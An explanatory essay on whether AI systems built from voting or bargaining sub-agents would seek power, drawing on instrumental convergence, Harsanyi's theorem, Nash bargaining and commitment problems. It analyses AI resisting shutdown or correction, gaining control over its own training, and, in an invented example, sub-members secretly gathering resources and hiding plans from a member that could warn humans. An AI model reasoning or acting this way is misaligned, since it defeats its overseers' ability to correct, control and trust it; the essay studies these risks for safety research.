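# Power-seeking in composite and bargaining agents

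## What are composite agents, and what is power-seeking?

Power-seeking is the pursuit of resources, influence or options for what they make possible later. According to an argument about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a system with almost any goal would have reason to gather power, and to resist people who try to switch it off or correct it, because more power would help it achieve that goal. The usual version of the argument is about a single agent with one consistent goal.

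Many decision-makers are composite agents, which have several members, each with its own goals, and a decision rule that turns those goals into a single choice. A committee, for example, has to settle its disagreements before it can act. A person who wants both a promotion and free evenings has to settle a similar conflict between their own goals. Engineers can also build AI systems out of parts that vote, bargain or hold a veto. Asking whether such a system would still seek power requires some vocabulary from decision theory.

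### Instrumental convergence

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro described "drives", tendencies that would appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. Such systems would model their own operation and improve themselves. They would make their goals explicit and act more and more like the rational agents of economics. They would try to prevent changes to their goals and corruption of the instruments that measure their success. They would also protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

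Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, illustrated the point with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if it is unplugged, so it has reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, pointed out that money would also help the robot, since it buys chess books, tutors and computing power. By then he had sorted the drives into four groups: self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement.

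In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the idea into a thesis he called instrumental convergence. An agent values a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Bostrom argued that some instrumental goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. Omohundro's list is similar, but it also includes the move towards consistent, utility-maximizing behavior as a separate drive, which matters for composite agents. Bostrom saw no general reason for an agent to remove every inconsistency, since an agent that expects nobody to exploit an inconsistency may lose little by keeping it.

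Resources are probably the easiest entry to defend. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modeled an agent that allocates resources among the regions of a small universe. They argued that resources only add to what the agent can do, so a surplus never hurts, and it helps whenever the best plan needs it. The agent in the model takes what it can get unless its utility function gives it a specific reason not to, but the model contains only one agent and one utility function.

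Instrumental convergence is a claim about what agents do by default, and it doesn't cover every conceivable goal. The wiki article *Instrumental convergence* allows that an agent with a small, bounded task and a built-in penalty on its own impact might take only the minimum it needs. The claim also doesn't require agents to want power for its own sake. They can seek it as a means to other goals, just as people on an airplane, in the same article's example, bought tickets only because they wanted to go somewhere.

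### What counts as power

In this debate, power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, whether through resources, influence or open options. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) defines this idea precisely using lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and every strategy open to an agent amounts to a lottery. On Tarsney's simplest definition, an agent has more power in one situation than in another if the first offers every lottery the second does and at least one more.

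Several of the convergent means count as power in this sense. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which is whatever happens without it. A surviving agent can usually get that same lottery by doing nothing, and it has others too. Free information never shrinks the set of available lotteries, because the agent can always act as if it had learned nothing. Money and energy enlarge the set in most directions, though Tarsney concedes that treating them as useful for every end takes some idealization.

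The definition has to leave out what the agent wants. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has objected that if power simply means the ability to get what you want easily, then the usefulness of power is true by definition and uninteresting. Tarsney's version avoids the worst of this objection, but it does not rank an agent's positions before and after a choice that opens some options and closes others, as most real choices do. For example, a firm that spends its cash on a factory can now make goods but can no longer buy ships, so the simple definition does not say whether it gained or lost power. Tarsney also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, which a composite agent may not do.

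### Utility and the four axioms

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. To make the distances between the numbers meaningful, decision theorists use lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has the example of a traveler who likes Cardiff best, Amsterdam least and Bangkok somewhere between. Suppose the traveler finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has 0.75. The expected utility of any lottery is then the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability, added up:

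EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + …

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, because multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them all, doesn't change its preferences. For the same reason, two people's utilities can't be compared without a further assumption. For example, two travelers can both give Cardiff a 1 even if one dreams of going there and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

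In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries fit this scheme if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Two of the axioms, transitivity and continuity, raise few problems here. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

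An agent's preferences are complete if, for every pair of options, it either prefers one or finds them equally good. Someone asked to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty might do neither, in which case their preferences are incomplete. If they found the options equally good, a small bonus added to one would make them prefer it. With incomplete preferences, they might still have no preference after the bonus is added.

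Independence requires that if B is at least as good as A, B remains at least as good when the agent mixes each of them with the same chance of some third thing. Suppose a parent has one concert ticket and two children. The parent doesn't mind which child gets it, yet strictly prefers tossing a coin to handing it to either. Independence forbids this preference, because a toss between two equally good outcomes can be no better than either one. People also break the axiom when gambling for themselves, in a pattern the economist Maurice Allais described in the 1950s, and philosophers still disagree over whether this is irrational.

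### Members, defaults and disagreement

A hiring committee's members are the people on it, and its decision rule might be a majority vote or unanimity. The default is the action or outcome that holds if the members cannot agree, which here means the post stays vacant. A company has members at several levels, including shareholders, managers and departments, and its budgets and votes serve as a decision rule. For the person torn between a promotion and free evenings, the members are a modeling device and nobody can identify the decision rule, but the person still chooses between staying at the office and going home.

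The disagreement point is the utility each member gets if bargaining fails. It often equals the value of the default to each member, but not always. For example, business partners who fall out may dissolve the firm instead of carrying on as before. One option dominates another if it is at least as good for every member and better for at least one.

### Four ways to combine members

Suppose Ada and Ben own a bakery. Ada wants it to grow, and Ben wants good bread and some sleep. They can adopt one of three plans or carry on as they are, which is both the default and the outcome if their talks fail. The Ada and Ben columns give their utilities, and the remaining columns apply the four rules with equal weights for the partners.

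| Plan | Ada | Ben | Weighted sum | Do both prefer it to the default? | Product of gains | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on (default) | 2 | 6 | 4 | – | 0 | 3.5 |
| Buy the rival bakery | 20 | 2 | **11** | no | ruled out | 6.3 |
| Open a second shop | 12 | 7 | 9.5 | **yes** | 10 × 1 = 10 | **9.2** |
| Buy a bigger oven | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | **yes** | 6 × 3 = **18** | 8.5 |

In the formulas, a(x) and b(x) are the expected utilities of plan x for Ada and Ben, d is the default, and w is Ada's weight, a number between 0 and 1.

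**Weighted sum.** The partners choose the plan with the highest value of

w·a(x) + (1 − w)·b(x).

With equal weights, they buy the rival bakery. Ben ends up worse off than if they had done nothing, but Ada's gain outweighs his loss.

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that a group must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the group and each member satisfy the four axioms and the group respects the Pareto condition. Under the Pareto condition, if one option is at least as good as another for every member, it is at least as good for the group, and if it is also better for some member, it is better for the group. The result holds however the group reaches its decisions.

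Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, base most of the proof on a comparison between a coin toss on which both members win a prize or neither does and a toss on which exactly one of them wins. Each member has a fifty-fifty chance either way, so each is indifferent, and by the Pareto condition the group must be indifferent too. Since the group maximizes expected utility, the values of "both win" and "neither wins" must have the same sum as the values of the two one-winner outcomes, which is what it means for the benefits to add up.

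A composite agent that meets the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem maximizes a single utility function, so any argument about single agents, including arguments about power-seeking, applies to it unchanged. Small violations of the Pareto condition change little. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proved that if a group breaks the Pareto conditions by no more than a given amount, its utility function stays within half that amount of a weighted sum. Giving up completeness has a larger effect, which Danan, Gajdos and Tallon studied in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*. In their extension of the theorem, a set of aggregation rules, utilitarian in a generalized sense, replaces the single weighted sum.

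**Unanimity with a default.** The partners leave the default only for a plan x with

a(x) > a(d) and b(x) > b(d).

Ben vetoes the purchase of the rival. The second shop and the oven both pass, but the rule doesn't choose between them, because Ada prefers the shop and Ben prefers the oven. The two options aren't tied, since a tie would be broken by making the shop slightly better for both partners. If the shop were worth 13 to Ada and 8 to Ben, Ben would still prefer the oven at 9. If the partners treat only their shared preferences as the bakery's, the bakery's preferences are therefore incomplete. What the partners do may then depend on who speaks first. Once they have bought the oven, it becomes the default, and Ben will veto a switch to the shop.

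**Nash bargaining.** The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to pick one agreement out of the many that would benefit everyone. The partners set aside any plan that leaves somebody below the disagreement point and maximize the product of the gains:

(a(x) − a(d)) × (b(x) − b(d)).

They buy the oven. The second shop has the larger total gain, 11 against 9, but nearly all of it goes to Ada, and multiplying the gains favors a more even split. The result also depends heavily on the fallback. If Ada had an outside offer that raised her disagreement utility from 2 to 7, the products would become 5 for the shop and 3 for the oven, and they would choose the shop even though neither of them had changed their opinion of either plan.

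**Weighted geometric average.** A geometric maximizer chooses the plan with the highest value of

a(x)^w × b(x)^(1 − w),

which for equal weights is the square root of the product. Utilities must not be negative for this to make sense. Here the partners open the second shop. The formula resembles Nash's, and with equal weights and utilities counted from the disagreement point it yields the same choice among plans that leave nobody below that point. Counted from anywhere else, it contains no veto. Had the second shop been worth 15 to Ada and 5 to Ben, the geometric average would still have favored it over the oven, 8.7 against 8.5, although Ben would rather have carried on as before.

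Geometric averaging can violate the independence axiom. Suppose the bakery wins a holiday for one, worth 9 to whoever goes and 1 to whoever stays behind. Sending Ada has a geometric average of 3, and so does sending Ben. A coin toss gives each of them an expected utility of 5, so its geometric average is 5. The partners therefore strictly prefer the toss, as the parent with the concert ticket did. Independence fails because the rule takes each member's expectation before averaging across members. Averaging within each outcome first and then taking the expectation would produce an ordinary utility function, which satisfies independence. Nash bargaining over lotteries violates the axiom for the same reason.

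The rules also require different information about the members. Tripling all of Ben's utilities doesn't alter his preferences, but it changes the option with the highest equal-weight sum from the rival bakery to the oven. Adding 10 to all of them doesn't alter his preferences either, but it changes the option with the highest geometric average from the shop to the rival bakery. Neither change affects the Nash choice. Someone building a composite agent therefore has to decide how members' units compare if it uses sums, and where each member's zero lies if it uses geometric averages.

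The numbers in the table are invented, and other numbers would make the rules agree, so the table is not evidence that bargainers acquire less than maximizers of a sum. Ada and Ben acquire something under every rule, even if it is only an oven. Given Harsanyi's theorem, the weighted sum almost certainly doesn't remove the reasons to gather resources, since an agent that uses it is a single maximizer with a complicated goal. A veto, a bargain or a geometric average could in principle work differently, because members may disagree about who controls a resource that would help each of them alone. But resources are useful for nearly everything, so members who agree on little else might still agree that they want more of them.

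## Why might a divided agent be safer?

A few writers have given reasons to expect a divided agent to be safer than a single maximizer, but they call their proposals conjectures or speculation, and nobody has proved the claim. A committee might deadlock before it does anything drastic. An agent in doubt about its goals might tolerate other people's goals. Members used to keeping promises to each other might also keep promises to humans, and one member on the humans' side might be able to restrain the rest. Other relevant work is about rationality and makes no claims about safety.

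### Deadlock

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the alignment researcher John Wentworth described a committee of two that must agree unanimously before it changes its pizza. One member wants pepperoni, with or without mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms, with or without pepperoni. The first vetoes swapping a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, and the second vetoes the reverse. The committee therefore keeps whichever pizza it has, whereas an indifferent agent would swap either way for free. Nobody can exploit the committee by leading it through a cycle of trades and charging for each one, because its preferences contain no cycle.

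More generally, if an agent chooses among finitely many options and its preferences have no cycles, some committee with vetoes would make the same choices. To build the committee, Wentworth places the options on several scales, so that the agent prefers B to A exactly when B is at least as high on every scale and higher on at least one. Each scale becomes the utility function of one member. The pizza example needs two scales. Members in this model approve any change that leaves them no worse off, which is slightly weaker than requiring every member to gain. Wentworth suspected that a similar result holds for choices under uncertainty, but he had not tried to prove it.

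He applied the model to people and financial markets and didn't discuss whether a committee would be safe. The model supports a safety argument only if drastic changes usually hurt at least one member. If each of five members had an independent 50% chance of losing from a proposal, someone would veto 31 proposals in 32. But the chances are not independent when a proposal brings resources that help with nearly every goal. Even the pizza committee has a clear preference in five of the six possible pairs among a plain pizza, a pepperoni, a mushroom and one with both toppings. It accepts every extra topping and refuses only to swap one topping for the other.

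Deadlock therefore restrains an agent only if gaining power would make at least one member worse off. The default outcome also has to be harmless, because members who can veto seizing a power station can also veto returning one the committee already controls.

Markets show how much a system with vetoes can do. In Wentworth's account, a market makes a trade only if no trader loses by it. What the market buys depends on which traders have grown rich, so no single utility function describes it. Anna Salamon's *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* (2024) makes a similar point about whole economies. (A VNM-agent, named after von Neumann and Morgenstern, maximizes a fixed utility function.) Suppose some people care a lot about a possible flood and spend their money preparing for it. If the flood doesn't come, they have less influence than if they hadn't prepared, so the chance of a flood changes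 what the economy does even in a dry year. This violates independence, but the economy still gets better at steering outcomes over time.

Salamon offered economies only as a possible example of a stable alternative to the utility maximizer, because she knew of no mathematics for how an economy protects itself from armies and thieves. She added that other stable kinds of mind might well kill us too, once powerful enough. Members might also sign contracts to get out of the deadlock. Wentworth and Lorell later considered this possibility in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023).

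### Doubt about goals

The computer scientist Peter Eckersley argued on safety grounds, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), that AI systems with power over people's lives should not have a utility function. He started from population ethics, where philosophers have proved that no complete ranking of possible populations can satisfy certain short lists of attractive principles. The principles require rankings that form a cycle. One requires the second population to be at least as good as the first, another requires the third to be at least as good as the second, and so on, until the last requires the first population to be better than the final one.

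Eckersley's remedy was to make the objective uncertain in one of two ways. The system can leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, much as a committee with vetoes does, or it can assign a probability to each comparison, such as a 70 percent chance that A is better than B. He proved that if n principles form a cycle, at least one of them must have a 1/n or greater chance of being violated by the system's ranking. Every complete ranking violates at least one principle in the cycle, so the n probabilities of violation add up to at least 1 and can't all be below 1/n. With four principles, at least one has a 25 percent or greater chance of being violated.

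The theorem is about ethics, and Eckersley connected it to power with two conjectures. The first is that powerful agents that are certain of their objectives, when those objectives are open-ended and more is always better, will try to disempower other agents in almost all cases. The second is that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will do so only if the others are a probable threat to a wide range of objectives. He reasoned that somebody will probably work against almost any specific goal, so an agent sure of its goal has more reason than a doubtful one to take away other people's ability to act. He also observed that totalitarian movements have often rested on moral certainty. That is suggestive, though certainty may also have served to justify power that their leaders wanted anyway.

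The exception in the second conjecture is important. Suppose an agent is torn between protecting forests and building houses. A logging company threatens the forests but supplies timber for the houses, so the agent has no settled reason to stop it. An operator who can switch the agent off threatens both goals, because the agent can't protect forests or build houses while it is off. Even if the agent is completely unsure which goal is right, it can be sure that staying on would serve either one better than being switched off. Omohundro's chess robot would have the same reason to resist unplugging if it were unsure whether to play chess or checkers.

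Instrumental convergence describes this case. People who can shut an agent down, retrain it or cut off its resources threaten nearly any goal it might have, so the conjecture offers the least protection to the people who supervise the agent. It would protect bystanders, and also rivals whose plans hurt some of the agent's possible goals and help others. Most people might belong to these groups, but they could lose the protection if owning land or energy that the agent could use for any goal counts as a threat. The exception would then cover a large part of humanity. If such ownership doesn't count, the conjecture implies that an uncertain agent would leave those resources with their owners, and Eckersley gave no specific reason why it would.

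Doubt would help supervisors if the agent believed that they knew more about the right goal than it did, because it would then have a reason to keep them able to answer its questions. Eckersley listed several things an undecided agent could do: ask for human supervision, do nothing, choose at random, look harder for a clearly better action, treat the options as equally good, or do research. But research on a hard moral question could take a lot of computing power. An agent that expects to resolve its doubts later also has reason to keep its options open until then, which is a way of keeping power.

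For the uncertainty to make an agent safer, the decision rule must also keep the possible goals separate. An agent that gives each goal a utility function, weights each function by the goal's probability and maximizes the sum has a single objective again. Eckersley rejected such weightings because he saw no acceptable rate at which to trade one goal for another, but a developer who wants a system that never gets stuck might well adopt one.

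### Keeping bargains

*Coalitional agency*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024), responds to the worry that as an AI becomes more intelligent, it will reduce its goals to a single simple one, probably one that humans would find worthless. Ngo thinks the AI's existing goals might resist this. They can't stay entirely fixed. For example, a medieval believer whose highest aim is to get their soul to heaven has to drop or adapt that aim on learning that souls don't exist. But goals with enough bargaining power could keep influencing how the agent develops, much as childhood ambitions still influence adults. Ngo calls this kind of agent coalitional. He draws partly on the researcher Scott Garrabrant's argument that the outcome of a bargain need not satisfy the independence axiom.

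A person can usually grant their younger self's wishes without giving up much, because they now know more and have more money. Ngo hopes that AIs will do the same for humans, since greater intelligence makes more mutually beneficial bargains possible. He also warns against wishful thinking about this and calls the whole approach speculative and vague.

The argument requires goals to behave like agents that understand their situation, which Ngo finds plausible for something as large as a worldview but less so for smaller parts of a mind. Bargaining among these goals must also affect what the AI becomes, although developers currently adjust an AI through training without asking for its consent. Ngo answered that AIs might come to select their own training data, steer their training by choosing what to explore or think about, or persuade humans to change the procedure. If that is how the bargains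 survive, the AI has gained some control over its own training, which is a kind of power that many safety researchers want to keep from it.

Finally, the agreements have to be binding, even though no court enforces them. A later, wiser version of the agent may find an old promise harmful and foolish. Ngo tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past self's promises has little reason to expect its future self to keep the promises it makes now. He made it a research goal to find out whether this reasoning holds.

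Even if it does, humans are not members of the AI. Breaking a promise to one member gives the others a reason to worry about the promises made to them, but breaking a promise to humans need not worry any member, provided the members can tell insiders from outsiders. In a comment under the essay, Ngo said he mainly had in mind obligations to agents that already exist. Humans already exist, so an AI that accepted such obligations would owe them something, but the habit of keeping internal bargains doesn't by itself require an AI to accept those obligations.

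Ngo's later formal work deals with whether members gain from joining together. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent each member by a probability distribution over outcomes, with more probability on the outcomes it favors, and use the logarithm of that probability as its utility. The composite agent's distribution is a weighted geometric average of the members' distributions, rescaled to add up to 1:

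P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … / Z,

where the β's are the weights and Z does the rescaling. They proved that with only two possible outcomes, two members who differ can't both gain by joining. With three or more outcomes, every member can gain. If the composite takes an ordinary weighted average of the probabilities instead, nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

Their subject was stability, but a small example with invented numbers suggests that bargaining could also strengthen power-seeking. Suppose two members each put 79 percent on getting more computing power, 20 percent on a favorite project and 1 percent on the other's project. With equal weights, the composite puts about 90 percent on computing power and 5 percent on each project. Each member's expected utility rises from −0.554 to −0.528, so both are better off with a composite that is more focused on getting computing power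 than either was alone.

### A member that could warn humans

Ngo also suggested that human safeguards might help even if an AI could get around them. If one member of the AI is on the humans' side, it could easily warn them about the others. That possibility might give this member more influence over what the AI does, even if it never sends a warning.

Nash bargaining shows how a warning could work even if it is never given. In the table below, which again uses invented numbers, a loyal member and another member choose between secretly gathering resources and working openly. The last three columns give the product of their gains for three disagreement points.

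| Plan | Loyal member | Other member | No way to warn: fallback 0 and 0 | Warning leads to targeted retraining: fallback 2 and 0 | Warning leads to full shutdown: fallback −5 and −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather resources secretly | 3 | 12 | **36** | 12 | **136** |
| Work openly | 6 | 5 | 30 | **20** | 110 |

If the loyal member can't warn humans, the two members agree to work in secret. If it can, and a warning would lead humans to retrain the AI in a way that suits the loyal member, that member has a better fallback if bargaining fails. The two then agree to work openly, and no warning has to be sent. But if humans would respond by shutting down the whole AI, and both members would hate that equally, they agree on secrecy again. A loyal member that didn't mind shutdown would have more leverage.

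The suggestion therefore assumes that a loyal member exists, that it can see what the others are planning, and that humans will believe it and respond in a way that improves its position. The other members have an incentive to hide their plans from it or cut off its access to humans. Developers may also find it hard to strengthen only the loyal member. Lee and colleagues found in their model that bringing out a benevolent persona in a language model also induces an antagonistic one. They call the pair Luigi and Waluigi, after the Nintendo character and his malicious counterpart. To a first approximation, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduced misalignment more than reinforcing Luigi alone.

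### Does selection favor coalition-builders?

Competition might decide which kinds of agents survive, whatever their designers intended. A commenter on *Coalitional agency* argued that evolution favors cooperation over power-seeking, and pointed to empires that respected local customs. In their view, larger agents succeed by building coalitions and smaller ones by joining them. They expected this tendency to grow stronger with intelligence, because well-coordinated coalitions would detect power-seekers early and destroy them. But they saw no guarantee that a superintelligent coalition would respect human values any more than humans respect those of ants.

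In a footnote, the commenter conceded that the empires were lenient "if you surrendered!" Their subjects kept their customs after giving up the power to refuse the terms. Building a coalition is also a way to gain power, because the builder can use the members' resources. A coalition that can find and destroy any rival already has a lot of power. Selection for coalition-builders could produce agents that gain power by recruiting instead of fighting, and people outside the coalition might not notice much difference.

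The commenter's argument is more convincing when many agents have roughly equal strength. An ambitious agent then has to consider that its neighbors could defeat it together. Once one coalition has outgrown the others, or most agents have joined it, too few remain outside to stop it.

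## When will members with conflicting goals agree to acquire resources?

A unanimity rule restrains power-seeking only if acquiring resources would leave at least one member no better off. Members with very different goals can often divide the resources so that every member benefits.

### Why nobody may want to veto growth

Suppose two members share 100 units of computing power equally. One uses its 50 units to search for new drugs, the other uses its 50 to compose music, and neither cares about the other's project. They can now raise the total to 130. An equal split would give each 65, but any split that gives the drug searcher more than 50 units and less than 80 leaves both with more than before, so neither has a reason to veto the acquisition. The numbers here and in later examples are hypothetical.

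Adding members doesn't change this. If five members hold 20 units each, the same growth can give each of them 26. Each extra member adds a possible veto, but the members decide how to divide the new units and can pick a division under which nobody loses.

In bargaining theory, the feasible set is all the combinations of utilities that the members can reach by agreement. More resources can't shrink this set, because the members can leave the extra ones unused. A larger set doesn't guarantee unanimity, though, since every new combination might be worse than the default for some member. Unanimity requires at least one combination that every member prefers to the default. Such a combination exists if the members can divide the resource freely, and each has a use for more of it and doesn't mind the others having more.

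Differences between the members can even make agreement easier. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) studies agents in distant parts of the universe who can't communicate but might still cooperate because they reason alike. They can gain from cooperating because their goals differ. Effort toward a goal usually has diminishing returns, so each agent may do better if all of them pursue a mixture of everyone's goals. Similarly, the drug searcher and the composer could easily agree on how to divide a shipment of microscopes and pianos.

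Growth is often risky, but a cautious member may still agree to it if a bolder member takes on the risk. Suppose a venture is equally likely to turn the 100 units into 180 or leave only 60. An equal split would give each member 90 or 30, which a cautious composer might refuse. But a bolder drug searcher can offer the composer 52 units whatever happens and keep the remaining 128 or 8, an average of 68. Both may now prefer the venture. The offer works only because even a bad result leaves enough to give the composer its 52 units. If failure would destroy the whole agent, no division can protect the cautious member, and its veto restrains the agent more.

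### Members who want each other to have less

So far neither member has minded the other's success. Suppose instead that each member's utility is its own share minus *a* times the other's share:

u₁ = s₁ − a·s₂

u₂ = s₂ − a·s₁

If the two members split g new units equally, each gains (1 − a)·g/2, so both gain when *a* is below 1. Under any split, their gains add up to (1 − a)·g. When *a* is above 1, this sum is negative, so at least one member loses and will veto the acquisition.

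Below the threshold, greater hostility narrows the range of splits that both members would accept. With 30 new units and *a* equal to 0.5, each member needs more than 10 of them. With *a* at 0.9, each needs more than about 14.2, so the split must be almost equal. Above the threshold, the members would agree to give up resources. If *a* is 2 and each gives up 10 units, each loses 10 from its own cut and gains 20 from the other's. Rival states that scrap missiles under a treaty may be in a similar position.

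The members need not be equally hostile. If member 1 counts each unit the other gets as a loss of a₁ units to itself, and member 2 likewise counts a loss of a₂, some split helps both whenever a₁ × a₂ is below 1. For example, if a₁ is 2 and a₂ is 1/4, they can agree to acquire 30 new units provided that member 1 gets between 20 and 24 of them. The more hostile member gets most of the gain, so both have a reason to exaggerate their hostility.

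When *a* is 1, u₂ is −u₁, so whatever helps one member hurts the other by the same amount. An equal split leaves both where they were. So under a rule that requires every member to prefer the change, exactly opposed goals block all growth.

Members with opposed goals also block everything else the agent might do, including useful work, so the agent is of little use to a designer. Their opposition can also end if they share even one preference. If one member wants a lake as high as possible and another wants it as low as possible, they can't agree on pumps. But if both also prefer clean water to dirty water, they can agree to acquire resources for cleaning the lake. Their goals rule out growth only if they conflict over everything the new resources could buy.

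Political scientists have debated a similar problem, called relative gains, in which states may care more about doing better than their rivals than about doing well. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal 1991) found that this concern impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more of them. A larger number of rivals may do less to help cooperation inside a composite agent whose members have vetoes. Suppose three members each value their own share minus the average share of the other two. If two of them take 15 new units each, both gain 7.5 and the third loses 15. Two states could sign such a treaty without the third, but under a unanimity rule the third member would block the deal.

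### Growth under Nash bargaining

Members who each have a veto still need a way to divide what they gain. The essay *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn’t solve the Shutdown Problem* quotes a proposal for an AI whose subagents all have vetoes, with the caveat that this leaves open how far the AI pursues each subagent's goals. The essay fills the gap with Nash bargaining, a natural choice. But a member who knows that Nash bargaining will decide the division may have good reason to veto acquiring more resources.

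Under Nash bargaining, member 2 may end up with less after the feasible set expands, even if the expansion raises the most that member 2 could get for each utility member 1 might get. Rachmilevitch (2010), in *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity*, recounts how the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky noticed this problem.

For example, suppose two members choose the feasible outcome that maximizes the product of their gains, and both get 0 if they fail to agree. In each pair below, member 1's utility comes first. Before growth, the feasible set is the region with corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0). The product is largest at (0.75, 0.75), where it is about 0.56. After growth, the corners are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.7) and (1, 0). The new region contains all of the old one, but the product is now largest at (1,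 0.7). Member 2's utility falls from 0.75 to 0.7, so it will veto the growth if it foresees this.

Member 2 loses because growth has reduced how much it must give up to help member 1. Before the growth, once member 1 had reached 0.75, member 2 had to give up three units for each further unit member 1 gained. Now it gives up only 0.3. Similarly, a new laboratory might make the drug research so productive that taking some computing power from the composer would hurt the music slightly and speed up the drugs a lot. Maximizing the product of gains favors such a transfer.

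The members can solve the problem by agreeing on a division before they acquire resources. They treat their old agreement, (0.75, 0.75), as the disagreement point and bargain only over the improvement. Nash bargaining then maximizes (u₁ − 0.75) × (u₂ − 0.75), which gives about (0.79, 0.76), so both gain. Member 1 would prefer 1 but accepts 0.79, because member 2 can veto the acquisition and leave member 1 with 0.75.

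A different bargaining rule might also help. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived one from a different set of axioms from Nash's. Their rule finds the most each member could gain without pushing the other below the disagreement point, then gives the members the largest feasible gains in proportion to those maximums. An egalitarian rule gives both members the largest equal gain that is feasible. The table compares the rules on the same example.

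| Rule | Before growth | After growth, bargaining from (0, 0) | After growth, bargaining from the old agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (0.75, 0.75) | **(1, 0.70)** | (0.79, 0.76) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.77, 0.77) | (0.79, 0.76) |
| Equal gains | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.77, 0.77) | (0.77, 0.77) |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does well in this example, but it can also give a member reason to oppose growth. Suppose both members can get their maximum of 1 at the same time. Growth then raises member 1's maximum to 2, but member 2 loses one unit for each unit member 1 gains above 1. Because member 1's maximum has doubled, the rule moves the members from (1, 1) to about (1.33, 0.67). Nash bargaining would have left them at (1, 1).

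Egalitarian rules avoid both failures. In *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, Samet and Kalai (1985) proved that, given some other weak axioms, only egalitarian rules are monotonic. A rule is monotonic if no member loses when more becomes feasible. They also showed that monotonicity is necessary and sufficient for full cooperation. However, egalitarian rules require somebody to compare the members' utilities on a common scale, which Nash bargaining doesn't require.

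Another advantage of equal gains is that the members reach the same outcome whether they bargain all at once or in stages, as the last row of the table shows. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, showed that rules that divide gains in fixed proportions let the members sign a binding interim contract while they wait to learn whether more will become possible. The contract protects everyone if the talks collapse and doesn't change the final result if they succeed, so nobody gains by refusing to sign. Under Nash bargaining, if member 1 knew that growth was coming anyway, it would refuse to make (0.75, 0.75) the new disagreement point, because it could get 1 by waiting.

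In some simple cases, gaining resources never hurts a member under Nash bargaining. *Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics* (1988) considers people who divide a stock of goods to which they have equal rights. When two people share a single good, an increase in the stock never hurts either of them under Nash's rule or Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Neither rule guarantees this with two or more goods. The drug searcher and the composer would therefore not be hurt by gaining computing power if that is all they share, but if an agent acquires computing power, land and electricity, one of its members could end up worse off. These results show that growth can hurt a member, but not how often.

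### Can the members trust each other to share?

Agreeing on a division beforehand protects member 2 only if both members keep to it. Once they have acquired the resources, member 1 would prefer to renegotiate with (0, 0) as the disagreement point, which would give it 1 instead of 0.79. If nothing prevents this, member 2 should expect it and veto the acquisition, even though both members would gain if they could commit to the original division.

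This is a commitment problem. The political scientist Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the same problem can cause wars. War destroys things, so some peaceful division would always give both sides more than they can expect from fighting, but states sometimes fight anyway because they can't commit to such a division. Suppose side 1 is weak now but will soon be strong. To keep the peace, it has to promise side 2 a generous share for years to come. Side 2 knows that side 1 will want to break the promise once it is strong, so side 2 attacks while it still has the advantage.

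Powell gives a condition for when this happens. Let M₁(t) and M₂(t) be what each side can secure for itself by force from time t onward, and let B be the value of everything they could divide from then on. The discount factor δ says how much a benefit in the next period is worth compared with the same benefit now. Bargaining breaks down if

δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left-hand side measures how much stronger side 1 is about to become, and the right-hand side is what the two sides would save by not fighting. For very patient states, if war destroys a fraction d of what they are fighting over and side 1's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ, the condition becomes Δ(1 − d) > d. For example, if war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over, side 2 attacks when side 1's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points.

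A member with a veto can keep another from growing stronger without fighting it. Suppose the drug searcher and the composer each get 50 units of computing time a year. New machines would raise the total to 130 from next year, but they would stand in the drug searcher's building, and the drug searcher could then insist on 90 and leave the composer 40. The composer doesn't believe the drug searcher's promise to share equally, so it has reason to veto the machines.

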